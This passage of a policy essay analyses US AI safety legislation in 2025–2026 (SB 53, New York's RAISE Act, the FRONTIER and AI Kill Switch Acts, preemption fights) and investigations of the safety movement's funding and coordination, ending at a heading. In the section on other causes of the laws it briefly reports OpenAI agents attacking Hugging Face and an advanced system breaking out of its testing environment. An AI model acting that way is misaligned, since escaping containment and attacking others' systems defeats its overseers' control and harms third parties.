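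Newsom then sought advice from a panel of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the panel favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of the report. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers had removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote.

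Encode sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so SB 53 is a partial success for a safety organisation. But most of the differences between the two bills came from the opposition. A panel led partly by an opponent of SB 1047 influenced SB 53 at least as much as the sponsors did.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, and the maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million. She signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

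Illinois followed with SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the sponsors of a federal bill were already planning for a national law to absorb all three states' rules. All three states have Democratic governors, so their laws are not evidence of how Republicans would treat a similar proposal.

Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the Republican leader there on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. In June Fiefia, a former technology salesman, won a state senate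 primary against a sitting Republican by 69.5% to 30.5%.

The Republican White House opposed a safety bill from Fiefia, a fellow Republican, two weeks before Hegseth attacked effective altruism by name and seven months before the September campaign. Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for the bill. The administration seems to have objected to the rules themselves.

### The attempts to override state laws

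Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. It threatens safety groups' main achievements, because they have done better in state capitals than in Congress. It would also override many laws that they had little part in.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the main attempts to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, lists preemption of state laws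 as one of the framework's seven priorities, alongside others such as child protection and copyright.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on state AI laws, and the AI safety movement is too small to take the credit for that result. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort, partly because the freeze threatened her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Child safety campaigners, unions and state officials of both parties also opposed it. Safety groups were part of this coalition and may have helped to hold it together, but the freeze would very probably have failed without them.

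The administration's choice of targets also suggests that it objected to regulation in general. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending was never a priority for people worried about extinction, but the Justice Department and xAI both sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority.

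### The federal bills of 2026

Members of both parties wrote safety bills in 2026.

| Bill | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft, March) | Marsha Blackburn (R) | Make CAISI permanent and collect data on AI incidents, along with rules on children and copyright |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin (R); Lori Trahan, Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam (D) | Require safety plans and audits; override state laws on AI development for three years |
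| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same six | Enact the draft's safety rules, with narrower preemption |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers keep the ability to shut down their systems |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (September) | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Bernie Sanders (independent); Greg Casar, Ro Khanna (D) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |

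The Great American AI Act would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explained that every large developer would also have had to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI.

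Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven parts cleared the House Science Committee in July but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats backed, according to *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists 11 cosponsors as of mid-November. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

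Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The next day, Trump called the prospect of an AI takeover a hoax. The Democrats' victories in November changed who would control the next Congress, but Trump can still veto its bills.

### A safety bill that safety groups fought

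The safety groups' reaction to the Great American AI Act is the best evidence of their priorities. The draft bill offered audits, incident reports and a stronger CAISI in return for preempting state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to press Trahan to oppose preemption, which Carson called a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption.

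In *The Flood*, Leicht, a policy writer who liked the draft, argues that the groups gave up real safety gains. He says they expected a better deal if they waited, and were bound to unions and child safety groups, their allies in the earlier fight over the freeze, who would never accept preemption in return for rules on catastrophic risk. He describes an ARI advertisement that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children and left out the bill's safety provisions. If he is right, the influence ran partly in the other direction, because a broad coalition limited what the safety groups could accept.

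The sponsors then retreated in two steps. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In July they confined preemption to new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, an arrangement called floor preemption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

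ARI wanted all of this, but so did others. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, had attacked the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a group of House Democrats including Lieu said the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue. In June, 203 state lawmakers wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. Rep. Lori Trahan's office credited feedback from Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, when it described the July revision, and the group now supports the bill.

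In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The larger concession came about two weeks after Democrats won both houses, when Trahan no longer needed as many Republican votes in the House. The election probably explains that concession better than the advertisements do.

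### Alliances across the parties

Safety organisations have found partners in both parties, and some Republicans have publicised the organisations' support. Senator Marsha Blackburn announced endorsements for her bill in April 2026. Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) lists ARI, Encode, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI beside the conservative group Concerned Women for America and the recording industry's trade body. Blackburn would have left the safety groups off a list promoting a bill with Trump's name in its title if she had feared they would embarrass her with Republican voters.

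In the Senate, Blackburn and Todd Young joined two Democrats in backing the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would let CAISI write voluntary standards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* lists ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and a software trade association among the bill's supporters. The bill requires little of companies, which makes agreement easier.

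Democrats and Republicans continued to cooperate during the September campaign against effective altruism. On 16 September, the day after the Pentagon's post, seven House Democrats and three House Republicans asked House leaders to act on AI. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists both Obernolte and Lieu among the signers. Lieu had rejected Obernolte's draft three months earlier. In November, Moran, a Texas Republican, became a co-chair of a new AI safety caucus with two Democrats.

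Bills on testing, shutdown and incident reporting attract sponsors from both parties, but the three named backers of the bill to ban superintelligence are all on the left. Despite Steve Bannon's demand for restrictions, no Republican legislator had yet backed that bill.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and he repeated the charge in August 2026. Leicht writes that safety groups made a similar accusation against industry, presenting preemption as proof that it had captured the Great American AI Act. Both accusations need to be checked against the bills.

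#### How it could work

Much of the cost of regulation is fixed. If audits and the staff to deal with them cost a developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, would spend less than 0.02%. Requiring a licence before a model's release would add delay, which hurts a company short of cash more than a rich one. Sacks called a regulator that issues such licences "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues for testing.

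Exemptions for small companies do not fully address this. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, and a well-funded newcomer could cross it long before it earned much. Under the June draft, the commerce secretary could also have updated key definitions without a new vote in Congress.

A strict shutdown rule could also favour Anthropic over a competitor that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, even if both had the same revenue. A company that runs its model on computers it controls can cut off users or shut the model down, but no company can recall weights that others have downloaded. This is the critics' strongest argument, because a revenue exemption would not help a developer of open models large enough to be covered.

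Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, also reports investor Gavin Baker's claim that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker was repeating what unnamed people had told him, so his claim is much weaker evidence than the content of the laws.

#### Who would have to comply

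Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and spare smaller competitors. The laws mostly support his claim. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The June draft used the same figure and, according to Hendrix, would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but its duties vary with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin, one of the bill's Republican authors, about focusing only on "the handful of companies" at the top.

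Those five companies face nearly equal costs and can all afford them, so the rules would do little to help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google. A start-up below the threshold would even have a small advantage until it outgrew that limit.

Kahn compares AI with San Francisco's restaurants, which face many safety rules and still number more than 3,000. He concedes that big chains find compliance easier. The comparison makes regulation look too harmless, because losing one frontier developer would matter far more than a city losing a hundred restaurants. His example of the car industry is better, because that industry has few large manufacturers and strict safety rules. He argues that regulation is not the main reason for its concentration.

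Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. This is plausible for laws on age checks or chatbots, which cover many companies, but it applies much less to frontier safety laws that exempt nearly every company. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

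#### What the companies supported

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, the strictest bill to reach a governor's desk, although a company trying to shut out rivals should welcome strict rules. OpenAI later asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported New York's law after Hochul weakened it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates now both support disclosure and outside audits. Companies seem to resist rules that could make them liable or delay a release, and to accept rules that resemble what they already do.

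Anthropic is the exception because it supported rules more consistently. It gave SB 1047 qualified support, endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year freeze, which would have removed rules it had to follow. Its behaviour is consistent with both sincere concern about safety and a commercial interest in a reputation for safety, and the laws are not enough to distinguish the two motives. They are evidence against the claim that Anthropic wrote rules to crush start-ups, because the start-ups are exempt.

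Preemption fits the idea of capture better. The Information Technology Industry Council and other trade groups whose members include large technology companies supported the June draft, which would have exempted developers from some state duties. Replacing several state laws with one federal law saves the largest companies money, whether or not it improves safety. But the revised bill gives them less of what they wanted, and Trahan's office did not quote CCIA among the organisations praising the FRONTIER Act.

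#### Who would sell the audits

Auditors could profit from these laws even if no AI company did. In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, which would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence. Neither bill became law that year, but the FRONTIER Act revives the idea of approved private verifiers.

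The non-profit Fathom promoted SB 813 and welcomed the federal bill. Fathom (2026) describes a market in which licensed verifiers compete and the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails. This competition is risky because developers may choose lenient verifiers. METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models inside AI companies, would be obvious candidates for licences. Licences would give safety organisations income and a permanent role in the law, so the complaint about Hendrycks and Gray Swan could return on a larger scale. AB 1405's independence rules were a sensible response to the problem.

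However, the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would let a commerce secretary appointed by Trump suspend a company's work, and in February Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A company that expected to control its regulator would be unlikely to choose a Trump appointee for the role.

### What else could have caused the laws

When legislators enact a rule that a safety group asked for, something else may have persuaded them. AI incidents are the most obvious alternative. OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days. When Houchin introduced the FRONTIER Act, she said that an advanced system had broken out of its testing environment "just this week", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But she and her colleagues had published the draft on 4 June, before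 the attack, so the incident can explain the new urgency but not the bill's main ideas.

Trahan had cited another event for the June draft, the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which she said had demonstrated enormous risk "in an instant". Advances in AI can therefore have the same effect as accidents. In September the causes became harder to separate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several new efforts in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to have the government assess AI systems, citing "rogue AI agent swarms". They had introduced the bill in 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face. The employees' warnings were a form of advocacy, but their effect came from publicity rather than from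 the employees' jobs.

Legislators also had good electoral reasons to act. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Such public pressure can explain why a politician wants an AI bill, but few voters have an opinion about a threshold of 10^26 operations or the licensing of verifiers. Those details come from specialists, and safety organisations' influence is most likely to be found there.

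Company lobbying helps explain what the laws leave out. Anthropic's objections narrowed SB 1047, and industry opposition helped defeat it. Khanna's record suggests that the pressure on a legislator can change a great deal. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 as a threat to small businesses and innovation, but co-sponsored a ban on superintelligence two years later. Safety advocates had wanted his support all along, so their requests alone cannot explain the change.

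Trump signed an order in early June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Safety organisations had wanted government testing for years, but they had little access to the White House, which had forced Collin Burns out of CAISI that spring. Roll Call describes the reviews as focused on cybersecurity, which Trump's security officials had their own reasons to worry about.

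## Investigations of the movement's money and ties

Critics of AI safety organisations have looked into who funds these groups and whom their staff know, because a bill's text seldom shows who persuaded its sponsors. Since 2023, reporters, bloggers and campaigners have examined tax filings, grant lists, old job titles and the timing of social media posts. Many of the ties they found are real, but they often draw conclusions that those ties don't fully support.

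The same ties can support four different claims about two organisations: that they share a funder; that their staff share a belief (such as that AI could wipe out humanity); that they coordinate, agreeing on a message or its timing; or that someone at the centre directs them. If Dustin Moskovitz gives money to both, they share a funder, but the grants alone are no evidence that he tells either of them what to publish.

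### Politico and the AI ethics researchers

Later critics drew on Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its reporter matched Open Philanthropy's grants with the biographies on Horizon's website, interviewed officials and critics, and found two fellows in photographs of a closed Senate forum. Besides the money for Horizon and RAND, he found a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public letter in May 2023 warning of extinction from AI. Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI.

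Politico inferred that the network was steering Congress's attention towards distant dangers and might benefit the AI companies with ties to it. Much of this argument came from AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased software. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, expected a licensing system to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because few competitors could meet its requirements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

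The people named in the article mostly disputed its conclusions rather than its facts. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and favour start-ups exempt from them. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said that it alone decided what to research and recommend. Some effective altruists thought the article biased, while others considered its complaint about conflicts of interest fair.

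Raji also called the network ideologically "homogenous", but its members disagreed about licensing. RAND's Jason Matheny recommended licences to Congress. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the two companies that Raji expected to gain, but he had tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

The ethics researchers objected to the movement's access to lawmakers as well as to its ideas. Venkatasubramanian said people felt they had one shot at AI legislation before Congress lost interest, so every meeting about extinction seemed to take time that could have gone to civil rights. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought Open Philanthropy's money still left these groups far behind.

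Moskovitz was one of a few very rich people on whom the AI safety movement depended, and Politico later examined other donors. In December 2023 it reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In March 2024 it reported that in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

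### Investors and open-source developers

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that fears of mass unemployment and extinction were exaggerated. He borrowed a theory about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast AI safety campaigners as the Baptists, but added that some were bootleggers too because they made a living from raising alarm. Andreessen also had a financial interest, since his firm backs AI companies and its investments could lose value under strict rules.

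Developers of open models were more concerned about the rules than about who was paid to promote them, since a company that depends on open models would oppose blanket restrictions whoever proposed them. In October 2023 Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng signed a Mozilla statement that defended openness as a way to make AI safer. The nationalist newsletter Dossier reported that by September 2026 Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce had joined Nvidia and Palantir in warning Congress against such restrictions on open models.

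### The Washington Examiner's reports on Horizon

By November 2025, conservative journalists were also investigating. The Washington Examiner found that two of Horizon's published profiles of its fellows mentioned work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. One fellow had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls. The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks's office was hosting a Horizon fellow when it wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's business in China.

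The headline claimed that Horizon had "secured influence". The profiles are better evidence of the fellows' work than of their influence, since almost anyone who joins the Bureau of Industry and Security will work on export controls. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions itself.

The Examiner also reported that the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had taken Horizon fellows. Heritage scholars have since argued that licensing AI would let the first licensed companies write the rules for everyone else. Taking the fellows evidently did not commit Heritage to the policies that critics attribute to effective altruism.

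### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks's phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 name for the shared interests of the armed forces and arms makers. The members of such a complex can profit from the same policy without a leader directing them. AFP reports that Sacks applied the phrase to organisations tied to effective altruism that want tougher AI regulation.

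The best guide to the material behind the phrase is the case Sacks made on 12 September 2026 on All-In, a podcast he hosts with three other investors. *Follow the Power*, a sympathetic account by amuse on X, sets out his evidence about Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. The Wall Street Journal appeared to have published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The first three people to share the thread with comments, all within 15 minutes, were Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project.

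The same account reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, listed 2025 grants of $516,000 to Encode and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. The account also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, although Wildeford works for a group with a different name. According to the account itself, no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

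This is good evidence of shared funding, and there is separate evidence that people planned the publicity. Coxon told CNN he had written the thread with a friend and asked others to share it to help it go viral, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns X and competes with Anthropic, said the episode looked staged but offered no proof.

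Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays a report from the technology publication Pirate Wires that a public relations firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked on Coxon's media appearances. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email, seen by its reporter, in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties, which was misleading if the report is right. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

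*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a Free Republic post, reproduces Pirate Wires' summary of its report. According to the summary, one source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a prominent safety advocate, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. That would be direct evidence of coordination, but it depends on one unnamed person. The firm is unlikely to be the movement's headquarters, because its clients have included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and fierce critic of effective altruism.

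The Journal's 18-minute lead is less certain than the other evidence. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* reports that Sacks got the timing from an acquaintance and that nobody can now check it, because the newspaper has updated its article. Even if he was right, the Journal may have received the news early under an embargo, as reporters often do.

Sacks also suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. In 2022, Coxon had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. amuse on X accepts that the scholarship doesn't settle whether he had such a plan. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) also describes Coxon as a long-standing believer with an organised network behind him, but thinks his fear of AI is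 heartfelt, which is compatible with his having planned a publicity campaign.

### From grants to theology and sovereignty

DataRepublican's network map grew out of the same surge of interest. She gathered more than 25 gigabytes of material about effective altruism and, just before releasing the map, published an essay explaining what she thought the connections meant. Relying more on philosophy than on records, she argues that effective altruists give extinction so much weight that they think even a tiny chance of it justifies almost any action, including coercion and cooperation with China.

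Her best point, which The Economist also made, is that nobody can reliably calculate the value of the distant future. She also uses figures from Rethink Priorities to suggest that 32 shrimp have the moral weight of one human. The figures estimate how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be compared with a human's, and she acknowledges that the researchers do not claim to rank the absolute worth of lives. But she treats what such calculations might justify as evidence of what effective altruists want, including power over both AI development and AI safety. Many of them do not take the calculations that far, and even a detailed map of their funding cannot establish what they want.

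The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues by analogy, comparing AI safety evaluators with the researchers who tracked online disinformation, whom it accuses of building a "censorship industry". It identifies one AI safety researcher who came from that field. It adds that METR collaborates with RAND and that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. Her views on immigration have no obvious bearing on how competently METR tests models, but mentioning them helps cast the organisation as left-wing for a conservative audience.

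Dossier put the nationalist case most fully. It accused Amodei and his allies of seeking an "AI cartel" and a "U.N. for AI", which it said would make the United States negotiate its technological future with China. It also called Moskovitz a Kamala Harris megadonor. The nationalists shared the 2023 critics' concern that safety advocates were too close to AI companies, and added objections about national sovereignty and partisan loyalty.

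The right was never united behind them, though. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how two ardent conservatives defended the right of states to regulate AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, turned against the ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025, and Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wrote an open letter asking the US Senate to remove it.

Criticism from the left also continued. On 23 November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* accused the movement of claiming to help distant strangers while its money increasingly went to other effective altruists. One example was the grant platform Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over FTX. In defence of the movement, Olvera cites GiveWell's estimate that its work has saved about 340,000 lives. That is serious evidence that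 the charity is not a sham, but a total accumulated over many years does not show where the money is going now.

### An investigation of the critics

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) applied the same kind of scrutiny to the movement's opponents. He founded the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, so he was not neutral. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine predated Coxon's resignation, and each became much more common after it.

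Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included Andreessen's firm, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the All-In podcast. Johnston concluded that the accusation of a concerted campaign applied to the accusers as well as their targets. He also found that people with no known industry ties, including some on the left, were posting heavily, and he conceded that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism.

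Because Johnston selected accounts that were already promoting the backlash, his sample cannot show what share of all hostile posts came from the industry. His inference also has the same weakness as Sacks's, because accounts that share funders and repeat one another's arguments within hours may be following a plan or may just read the same feed. Complaints about METR rose when Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators a place inside AI companies. This timing is more revealing, and it suggests that new access did provoke some of the hostility.

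### A chain of ties in the Stanford Review

On 29 October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang, who wrote the article, looked up people's accounts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and combined them with their past jobs, political donations, marriages and former relationships, and with the number of minutes between posts on X.

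One chain in the article leads from Tallinn to Amodei's September essay.

| Link | The Stanford Review's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | He founded it and leads it | He is its main donor, but recommenders assess the applications |
| Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute | He founded it and leads it | He is one of five co-founders; two others, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have led it |
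| The two funders and Encode | Both support Encode | The fund lists $516,000 for Encode in 2025, according to amuse on X |
| Encode and the employees' letter of July 2026 | Encode helped to organise it | The letter acknowledged Encode's support |
| Encode and Coxon's thread | Calvin shared it within 15 minutes | amuse on X gives the same timing, and Coxon had asked people to share it |
| Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay | Both belonged to one planned campaign | No known document connects them, and Amodei had proposed much of his programme in June |

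The funding links are sound. The mistake about the Future of Life Institute presents a co-founder as the head of two separate funders, which makes the chain look much more like one man's project. The charge of premeditation rests on the last link, which has the least support.

Wang's article correctly says that the safety researcher Paul Christiano once roomed with Amodei. Open Philanthropy's notice of its 2017 grant to OpenAI disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* mentions only Karnofsky as Amodei's former roommate.

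Wang is less convincing about Steven Adler, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, the other group that supported the employees' letter. Wang ties Adler to effective altruism through the Roots of Progress Institute and calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a fellow effective altruist. Crawford is better known for the progress studies movement, which promotes faster technological growth, and he has written about how it differs from effective altruism. Wang also leaves out Adler's years as a safety researcher at OpenAI, a much simpler explanation for his interest in a letter from AI company employees.

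An account on the EA Forum is weak evidence of belief, because anyone can open one, including the movement's critics. The article quotes no reply from the people it names. It grants that a slowdown might reduce the risk of extinction, then asks whether AI safety is a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", without suggesting what they are.

Wang points out that Representative Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. This timing also has an innocent explanation. Advocates who have wanted a slowdown for years keep arguments, contacts and draft bills ready for an event that seems to prove them right. They can then respond so quickly that outsiders may suspect them of planning the event.

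### Protest groups with a safety organisation behind them

The strongest evidence of concealed organisation concerns two protest groups and comes from records and job descriptions rather than social ties. Humans First calls itself a conservative movement and held protests against data centres in July 2026. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) describes a Fox News Digital review of the group's incorporation records, which listed staff of the Center for AI Safety as its initial employees. NBC News had already found that the Center also lent the group money to start.

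Townhall's label of a "left-wing network" depends more on the Green Party members who helped organise some of the protests. Humans First had begun as a bipartisan project, and in April it openly employed a head of "Left Coalition", so the left's involvement was not secret. Townhall also illustrated its argument with posts from the Innovation Council, which supports Trump's AI plans and had its own reasons to belittle the protests.

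Irreplaceable, a campaign to pause AI and put it under public control, launched on 28 August 2026. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign was offering organisers of student walkouts $2,000 a week, that it disclosed no donors, and that its strategist Jeremy Ornstein also worked for the Center for AI Safety. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship told effective altruists that Irreplaceable originated from the Center.

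A protester who believed either campaign had developed without help from a safety organisation could reasonably feel deceived. In both cases, one organisation supplied another with staff, money or the original idea, which is a much closer tie than a shared donor. This is evidence about the Center for AI Safety's own projects, not about METR, Horizon or Anthropic.

### Who could give the orders

Grants would be the easiest way to control the whole movement, because a funder can refuse money to projects it dislikes and applicants may adjust their plans to please it. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he struggled to find applications worth supporting, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could pay for. Groups proposed their own projects, and the fund chose among them. This gives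 donors great power over which organisations grow, but much less over what grantees post from day to day.

The movement is also easier to study than its critics imply. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a project for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, which attempted that spring to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. The work relied almost entirely on public information. Its author expected a large influx of new money later in the year, so there will probably be more ties to investigate.

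The evidence for shared funding is therefore strong. The evidence for shared belief is fair among the groups that campaign on extinction but poor for effective altruists as a whole, many of whom do not expect AI to kill everyone. There is good evidence of coordination in particular campaigns, including Coxon's announcement and the employees' letter, but no investigation has found an instruction from a donor or leader to the wider movement.

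Shared belief can also spread without money. Mowshowitz says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Representative Greg Casar came to fear extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Casar and Bernie Sanders announced their bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. Even Sacks did not think that Sanders had planned the resignation. A map of grants would not include Casar, though he did more than most grantees to produce a bill that addresses this fear.

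### The attack on Altman's home

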